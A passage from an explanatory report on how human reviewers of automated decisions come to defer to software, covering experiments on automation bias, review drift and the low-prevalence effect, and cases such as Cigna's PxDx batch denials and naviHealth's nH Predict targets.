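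Even without the countdown, the pathologists shifted their estimates towards the AI's by more than the average of about 30% found in earlier research on advice, which Rosbach and colleagues summarise. They also shifted towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though by less.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was about 0.18 on the same scale, three times the effect of the countdown, but only two participants had under five years' experience. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence may have made them less careful, or agreeing with the AI may have reassured them.

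Rosbach and colleagues warn that a countdown differs from a high volume of cases, the usual source of time pressure in a pathology department. A countdown gives every image the same ten seconds, but a reviewer with a long queue can skim nine cases and spend an hour on the tenth. The result then depends on whether she picks the right case to study closely. She also gets tired and knows every extra minute makes the next person wait.

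Earlier experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. One possible reason for relying on it less is that weighing advice takes time, so a person in a hurry may find it quicker to ignore the advice.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

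When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search millions of stored prints and return a ranked list of the most similar. A human examiner then compares the crime-scene print with each candidate and decides whether both came from the same finger. The ranking suggests to the examiner which candidates are most likely to match, though the computer doesn't declare a match.

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the ranking affects the decision in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011). Their subjects were 23 qualified examiners who didn't know they were in an experiment. The examiners received the lists through their ordinary casework software, so they had good reason to take the task seriously. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2012 as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition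 in Forensic Science*.

In the main experiment, each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality. Half came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, which made 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in all. Most lists contained no true match, as in real casework. In the others, the researchers placed the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to compare every candidate on the list, even after finding a match.

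Examiners missed the true match in 27% of the 1,832 comparisons that included one, either ruling it out or calling it inconclusive. The miss rate was 26% when the match came first, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% when it came last. These differences were not statistically significant, so on average the match's position had no clear effect on whether examiners missed it.

But the examiners spent significantly longer on a matching print when it was first on the list, and the shorter the comparison, the more likely they were to miss a match. When Dror and Wertheim took comparison time into account, they found that examiners making quick comparisons were more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top. In long comparisons, this difference mostly disappeared.

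This fits the idea that people rely more on a computer when they hurry, but doesn't prove it, because nobody made the examiners hurry. They set their own pace, and they may have moved quickly through prints that were hard to read or that they had already decided to reject. Dror and Wertheim note that the link between short comparisons and errors in their data isn't evidence that one caused the other.

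Examiners also made 49 false identifications, matching a mark to the wrong person's finger. These clustered in the first two positions on the list. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 were slips with the mouse, because the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which everyone knew was impossible. The other 12, about one for every 300 lists, also clustered near the top.

A candidate near the top might simply look more like the mark, since the computer ranks by similarity. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners picked a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down the same list. This only partly answers the objection, because a lookalike can fool an examiner before they reach the right print. After Dror and Wertheim set aside possible slips, too few of these wrong choices remained to be statistically significant.

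In one of two further experiments, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers had shuffled the computer's order. In the other, neither shuffling nor the position of the match had an overall effect.

A ranked list from a large database can also mislead an examiner who has no bias. If a computer searches tens of millions of prints for the closest one, it will sometimes find a print from the wrong person that is remarkably similar. This contributed to a false identification after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, when the FBI matched a print to an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Examiners therefore need to require a closer resemblance when a computer found the print than when it belongs to someone they already suspected.

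Investigators face a similar problem with fraud scores. The software flags claimants whose records look suspicious, so an investigator who reads the same records tends to find them suspicious too.

### Call screeners who rejected wrong scores

Some reviewers are much harder to mislead. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a computer model calculates from county records.

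For a time, a technical fault caused the model to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that screeners' decisions had changed after the model was introduced, so the screeners were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

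This is some of the best evidence available, because the screeners were doing their real jobs with real families, and their work is close to a benefit investigator's. But a score was "wrong" here if it differed from the one the model should have produced, whether or not the child was in danger. The screeners noticed a malfunction, which may be easier than noticing that a working model has misjudged a family.

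Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also found less deference than the laboratory research would suggest. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made fictional decisions about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information in the file gave them reasons to doubt the advice. In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

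The court and patent studies left open whether people treat a computer's conclusion differently from a colleague's. In these experiments, people treated the two alike. But they could have trusted both too much, which comparing the two wouldn't reveal. They also read only one short scenario, so they were under no time pressure.

Participants in the second experiment showed a different bias. They were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert, so their caution may not be typical of officials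 in other years or countries.

### Experts doing their own work

Much of the laboratory evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) sorts studies of AI advice by participants and task. Many participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments and earn more by finishing quickly.

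| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks | 5 | 0 |
| Experts on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on realistic tasks | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

Ziadeh and Knoche report that nine studies found bias, but the studies in their groups add up to ten. Still, every study that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks.

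Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check the advice properly. That is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions that are hard to check, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Experts are also hard to recruit, and a study with 20 or 30 of them can easily miss a bias that would show up clearly among several hundred crowd workers.

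Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from being swayed by a machine's finding. The pathologists and fingerprint examiners were swayed while doing work from their own fields, and the fingerprint examiners believed the cases were real. The survey's findings are a good reason not to apply a percentage from crowd workers to a benefit agency, but they don't justify assuming that trained investigators are immune.

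An overworked investigator may find the comparison with crowd workers uncomfortable. She cares far more about the result than they do, but if her manager counts closed cases, she too benefits from finishing quickly.

### Other information, time and authority

The Allegheny screeners had information that the model lacked, because its score came from county records and they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. They could also look up the family's history themselves, so a score that didn't fit would have stood out. The pathologists had only the image that the AI had already analysed. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the clinical background and the other views of the slide that a pathologist might normally consult.

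In the countdown experiment, the pathologists had less time but still had all their evidence, because it was on the screen. An investigator whose caseload leaves her short of time also loses evidence, because she has to skip the calls to the employer and the claimant. The pathology results may therefore understate how much time pressure harms investigations.

More information doesn't help if the reviewer looks only for facts that support the finding. The screeners had an advantage here too, because the call came first and they had usually begun to form a view of the family before they saw the score. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI's recommendation when they see it before forming their own hypothesis.

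The screeners could also act on their doubts. They needed a supervisor's approval to override the model in the highest-risk cases, and they often got it. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't vary the number of calls, so we can't tell from their study whether screeners would have kept asking for approval with twice as many families waiting. A conversation with a supervisor may take only ten minutes, but screeners can save that time by accepting the score.

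## How review changes over months and years

An investigator who checks every finding in her first month may be signing most of them unread a year later, although the procedure hasn't changed. This review drift can happen even to a conscientious investigator, because what she learns from her cases can mislead her.

### How a careful reviewer stops checking

Suppose she starts with no idea how often the software is wrong, and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After n findings, of which k turned out to be wrong, her best estimate is

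estimated error rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If the first 50 findings an investigator checks all hold up, she will estimate the error rate at 1 in 52, or about 2%. At two hours each, those checks will have taken her 100 hours, or more than three weeks at 30 usable hours a week.

A check is worth its time only as long as

error rate × catch rate × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose two hours of her time cost £60, a full check catches 75% of wrong findings, and each one caught saves a claimant £2,000. At an error rate of 1 in 52, the average check prevents about £29 of harm, which is less than it costs. She would have reached the break-even error rate of 4% after 23 findings without an error. If a wrong finding cost the claimant £5,000, she would have reached the break-even point after about 60.

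Her reasoning is sound, but 50 findings are a small sample. Even if all 50 hold up, the same calculation gives a 5% chance that the true error rate is above 5.7%. Her checks also miss a quarter of the errors. If 5% of the findings are wrong, the average check prevents £75 of harm, so she should keep checking. But about four in ten investigators reviewing that software would find no errors in their first 24 checks, and they would all stop if they followed her reasoning.

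In practice she may stop sooner, because she spends the two hours and someone else bears the £2,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms won't keep people attentive to a system that rarely fails. Employers have to reward vigilance explicitly, and this costs them more as the system becomes more reliable.

### Unchecked errors count as successes

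Once the investigator stops checking, she has little chance of finding out that she was wrong to stop. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 10%, and she signs the next 500 findings unread. About 50 are wrong, but nobody questions them. If she counts all 500 as correct, her estimate of the error rate falls from 1 in 52 to 1 in 552. A claimant may eventually win an appeal, but she may not hear about it for months, if at all.

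Hurried checks mislead her in a similar way, because she sees only the errors she catches. In the overloaded team described earlier, 20% of findings were wrong and a 30-minute check caught a fifth of those, so an investigator would see errors in only 4% of her cases. From that figure, she would conclude that a two-hour check prevents £60 of harm and barely pays for itself, when it actually prevents £300. A heavy caseload can therefore start a drift that continues after the caseload eases, because an investigator who has two hours for each check again may no longer think the check is worth that much time.

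Real reviewers may not keep count as neatly as those in this model, but experiments have produced a similar pattern. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with a computer's prediction on the screen. After a round in which every prediction was right and they received feedback on their own performance, participants relied on the computer more and made more mistakes when it was later wrong.

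Kokje and colleagues showed 94 participants, recruited from universities, predictions that were about 93% accurate throughout, but told them the system was 95% accurate in one block of trials and 70% accurate in another. Wrong predictions misled participants less in the block with the lower stated accuracy. So a reviewer's belief about the error rate seems to affect how easily the system can mislead her, as assumed in the model.

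In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports a similar pattern from his own research. People who used systems that gave them direct answers came to rely on them more over time. When the system gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. He argues that productivity targets and a shortage of time encourage the same habit in government offices. His article is a summary for policymakers and gives no figures for how quickly the reliance grew or how many errors people missed.

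### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Even a reviewer who still checks every finding may miss a larger share of the errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it in visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

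A person reviewing the findings of a good system is looking for a rare target, a wrong finding. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) studied a similar task in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*. They asked 224 people, about half of them forensic science trainees, to compare 100 pairs of fingerprints and decide whether each pair came from the same person. For some participants half of the pairs matched, and for others 90% did.

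| Mistake | When 50% of pairs matched | When 90% of pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a non-matching pair | 45% | 70% |
| Rejecting a matching pair | 29% | 13% |

If each pair were an automated finding of a match, the catch rate would have fallen from 55% to 30%. The trainees told prints apart better than the novices overall, but the rarity of non-matches affected them just as much. Making participants compare the prints area by area before deciding didn't help either.

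Participants hadn't become worse at seeing differences. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such experiments, separates a person's ability from their leaning towards one answer. If h is the share of matching pairs that someone accepts, and f is the share of non-matching pairs that they accept, then

sensitivity = z(h) − z(f)

bias = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. A negative bias means leaning towards "match". The average bias moved from −0.24 to −0.90 when matches were common, while sensitivity didn't change significantly. People needed less evidence to call a pair a match, because most pairs were.

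This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes. With 90 matching pairs out of 100, participants would make about 19 mistakes at the error rates in the table, compared with about 31 at the rates of the group with equal numbers. But they would also accept seven of the ten non-matching pairs instead of four or five. For a police force, each wrongly accepted pair is a potential accusation against the wrong person, and a manager who counts every mistake equally would see only the lower total.

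Job experience may not keep people from missing rare problems. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, gave an identity-card task to people with at least a year of professional screening experience and to people with none. Both groups let more fakes through when fakes were rare. The first of the three experiments included only 24 professionals, too few to rule out a modest advantage, but the other two also found no difference between the groups.

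*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent pooled estimate, based on 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that there was no target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, though, so the true average may be lower.

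A larger doubt about applying this to investigators is that they seldom find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect in experiments that gave people this feedback after every trial, as Growns and colleagues did. In some classification experiments without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count more borderline items as the rare kind. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the effect in a benefit office, as Caruso and colleagues warn for applied searches in general.

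If the effect does carry over, improving the software can lower the catch rate for the errors that remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong and reviewers catch 55% of the errors, so they miss 45. Engineers then reduce the number of wrong findings to 80, but reviewers now see fewer errors and catch only 40% of them. They miss 48, so slightly more people end up with a wrong decision than before the improvement.

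A large improvement would still be worth having. At the rates in the fingerprint study, cutting wrong findings from 500 to 100 would reduce the number that reviewers miss from 225 to 70. Assuming that reviewers will still catch 55% would give an estimate of 45, which is too low.

Some evidence of this comes from recruitment. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each evaluated 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or no AI.

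Rarity can also favour the person under suspicion. When most alerts are false, as in the Carer's Allowance figures, reviewers who have dismissed many in a row may start to miss the few real overpayments.

### Programmers who approved more as they reviewed more

Researchers can observe drift directly only by following the same reviewers over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Habituation at the Gate* with 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. They collected 11,429 reviews over seven months and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews.

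Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, between the first and last tenths of reviewing experience. The smaller rise is safer to rely on because it comes from comparing each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones.

The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient overall. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The AI agents also weren't submitting smaller changes, which would have been easier to approve. Approval of AI changes was more closely related to how many of them a person had already reviewed than to the date.

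Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were mostly getting used to the agents and inspecting their code less. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and fell most among the people whose approvals rose most. The median time between an agent submitting a change and someone reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog and gave each change less attention once they reached it.

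The comments are weaker evidence than they look, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The main agents all received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved. If it did, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. They may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and which to do themselves.

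*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed volunteers for four weeks as they talked to an AI about possible misinformation. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose to 28.5% from a baseline that the paper reports inconsistently, as both 20.9% and 23.0%. The researchers' measure of independent thinking in the conversations showed no measurable change. The volunteers were learning to judge claims and had no authority over anyone's case, so this is indirect evidence for a benefit office.

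### Judges who went back to their old habits

Reviewers can also come to follow a system's recommendations less often over time. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. A tool classified each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The presumption for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without payment, but judges could overrule it.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, a study of more than a million criminal cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

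By then many judges were routinely overruling the tool. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without monetary bail, departing from the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Judges also differ widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

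Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found a similar decline among judges in felony sentencing. Risk scores influenced sentences, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The judges had not necessarily become better at spotting wrong scores, since a high override rate can come from careful checking or from a judge who sets bail as she always has and barely looks at the tool. Following the tool more closely had drawbacks too. In Kentucky, Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases.

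The feedback judges receive could explain the direction of the drift. A judge may well hear about a defendant she released who then committed a crime, but she can't find out whether someone she kept in jail would have come back to court. A judge who hears only about releases that went badly will come to distrust a tool that recommends release. An investigator who confirms a wrong finding and hears nothing more will gradually come to trust the software, and both can think they are learning from experience.

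### More reminders, but no clear fatigue over time

Doctors and nurses receive many computer alerts, and "alert fatigue" has become a common explanation for why they ignore them. They may wear out over time, as the phrase suggests, or they may simply have too many alerts to deal with at once. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations on records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013.

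The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Clinicians who received more than the median number of reminders accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also dropped by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

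Ancker and colleagues got the 30% figure by comparing clinicians with one another, though people often cite it as if the same clinicians had become less responsive as they received more reminders. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, or patients for whom more of the reminders were irrelevant, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to look for change over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that clinicians pay steadily less attention to reminders. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical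 trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues also found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This does not rule out an effect of caseload, because a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many hours and have the same time for each patient. The number of reminders in a single visit is closer to the pressure on an investigator whose findings arrive faster than she can check them.

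One result suggests that a reviewer's first decision can influence later ones. When a clinician had dismissed a reminder and it came up again for the same patient within the year, they dismissed it 87.9% of the time. If they had accepted it the first time, they dismissed the repeat 51.9% of the time. The clinician may have a good reason, such as a patient who always refuses the vaccine. But an investigator who has already confirmed one finding against a claimant may look less closely at the next.

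### Spanish police and Polish job centres

Writers on automated government often cite two very high rates of agreement between officials and software as evidence of rubber-stamping. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. A 2014 study found that officers kept its risk score in 95% of cases. In Poland, software at job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

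Both figures come from decisions by real officials, but neither shows whether their review changed over time. The Spanish officers might have overruled the score far more often when it was new, or they might have kept it in 95% of cases from the first week. The Polish clerks may never have checked the profiles closely, in which case there was no drift. We also can't tell how many scores and profiles the officials should have changed without knowing how many were wrong.

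The claim that Spanish officers override less when they are busier would be directly relevant to caseload, but it has little support. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of VioGén took it from a 2020 publication by Estévez Mendoza, not from its own data. Spain overhauled VioGén in January 2025, so neither the claim nor the 95% figure describes the current version. The Polish figure is also historical, because the government abandoned profiling in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

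Researchers have observed programmers' and judges' review decisions change over months or years, in opposite directions. They have also seen people miss more errors after a run of good advice, but only in experiments. It is reasonable to infer from these results that investigators catch fewer wrong findings the longer they do the job, but confirming this would take something like placing seeded cases in the same investigators' queues year after year.

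## How targets, batch approval and dropped checks make agreement the easiest outcome

The managers who set a reviewer's targets and the designers who build her software together determine how much work it takes to reject a finding. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes half an hour, a reviewer with a long queue will mostly agree, even if she doesn't particularly trust the computer.

Most of the evidence for this comes from journalists, court filings and official inquiries. It describes real insurers, government departments and the people who worked for them. But some of those organisations dispute it, and it doesn't compare the same reviewers under different procedures.

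### Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, did these reviews in bulk.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the conditions for which Cigna will pay for it. If the two don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

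According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed PxDx denials without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 of them. To disagree, a doctor would have had to pick a claim out of the batch, find the patient's file and read it. Cigna also sent the directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read files would have fallen behind colleagues who didn't.

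Company documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it doesn't show how long a doctor spent reading any one claim. A doctor who read one file for 50 minutes and then signed 2,499 other denials with a click would also average 1.2 seconds. The average does limit the total reading time, because 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each come to only 100 hours, shared among all the doctors. Ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 200 doctors with 30 usable hours a week.

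Better evidence comes from Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He also said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, a rival insurer. UnitedHealthcare didn't directly say whether it uses one.

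Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with correct diagnosis codes, and it has described the system as a check of the codes on common, low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't prevent any care.

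A computer can tell whether a code is on a list, and a doctor's signature adds little to that, but Cigna's letters told patients that their care was "not medically necessary", which is a judgement about the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received such a letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

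One bad denial doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved or how many it sent to doctors, so the 300,000 denials aren't enough to calculate an agreement rate either.

Cigna would have learned little about its error rate from appeals. The company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, it would have learned of errors in no more than 5% of cases. Patients who later sued put the appeal rate at roughly 0.2% in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but they took that figure from research on plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces, not from PxDx.

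The patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. They say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead on 30 March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them.

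The judge also accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, and the case is still named after her. Patients evidently can't always tell whether PxDx was involved in their denial.

Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides told the court that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other affected patients. The court has set the California trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether signing in batches counted as review may be more than a year away.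 A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays

Cigna's doctors had no file in front of them. The reviewers at naviHealth were nurses and therapists who worked directly with the patients, and they were reportedly under pressure to meet a target.

naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare. It manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme. Its software, nH Predict, estimates among other things how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. A care coordinator then follows the patient's progress and decides whether to authorise more time.

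On 14 November 2023 the health news organisation STAT reported that the company had pressured medical staff to cut off payments strictly according to the algorithm. KFF Health News summarised the story the same day in *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* (2023). The awards entry for STAT's series, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees who didn't keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says the target applied even when Medicare's rules justified more days.

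For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An overall target doesn't require every stay to be that close, since stays that run over can be offset by others that end early. But if a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, and her manager applies the target to her own list, she has ten spare days for all of them. One patient with a slow-healing wound could use all ten. She has nothing to explain to her manager if she ends a stay on the predicted day, but if she extends it, she may miss her target even if she is right about the patient.

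STAT's first example shows how closely an insurer could follow a prediction. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series, an algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17. The insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case isn't evidence about UnitedHealth's own plans.

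UnitedHealth says the nH Predict algorithm is only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that a coordinator may approve care but may not deny it. If she can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, and only these doctors can refuse coverage. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on the algorithm.

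In principle, this arrangement favours the patient, because one person can extend a stay but it takes two to end it. A 1% target would undo much of that protection, because extending a stay would count against the coordinator, and it is the only decision she can make alone.

The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, although they decide the final dates. So a prediction can affect a patient's stay even if no doctor looks at it. If the software predicts 17 days, someone may well ask around day 17 whether the insurer should stop paying. For a similar patient with a prediction of 25 days, that review might not happen for another week.

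The US Senate has investigated UnitedHealthcare, mostly over whether it authorised post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. The 1% target concerned how long patients stayed once they were admitted to that care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the insurer denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

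Denials rose while UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews, but that doesn't prove automation caused the rise. In early 2021 the company tested a model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but reviewers who had begun to trust the model too much would also have worked faster and denied more. The Senate staff warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp a recommendation even where the software can only approve requests.

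More recent figures suggest that the first review of admission requests works badly. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a federal inspector general's finding that the company reversed 99.7% of its denials of nursing-facility admission when patients or their doctors appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed could be sounder. Still, a reviewer who had read the appealed cases carefully should have caught more of the errors at the first review.

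nH Predict may have had nothing to do with those denials. The inspector general looked at requests from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the software for admission decisions in May 2023.

A lawsuit that patients and their families filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 may produce documents that could settle the dispute over the target. A judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025 but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on care. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

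In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the patients suing UnitedHealth until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

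### The Home Office asked for reasons only when officials disagreed

Requiring officials to explain only their disagreements can also make them more likely to agree. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration officials should pursue and what they should do next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted documents about the tool after a long freedom-of-information dispute, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to the group's reading of the documents, officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but no explanation for accepting one.

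Short explanations add up when the queue is long. An investigator at the invented agency described earlier gets 12 wrong findings a week and has 30 minutes to check each finding. If every rejection needs a ten-minute explanation, rejecting all 12 means two hours of explaining. She could save that time by agreeing with them, and use it to check four other findings.

Written reasons for rejections let a supervisor spot officials who overrule the tool out of habit or prejudice, and they help engineers find out where it goes wrong. The Home Office could have kept these benefits and removed the imbalance by asking officials for a reason when they agreed with the tool as well.

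The Home Office says that IPIC is a rules-based tool for organising work, and that an official considers every recommendation on its merits. Many officials may do so even though rejecting a recommendation takes extra typing. Allegheny County's call screeners often rejected wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do it. The paperwork shows which answer is easier for an official to give, but not whether the difference in effort changed any decisions.

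### Robodebt replaced officers' enquiries with an average

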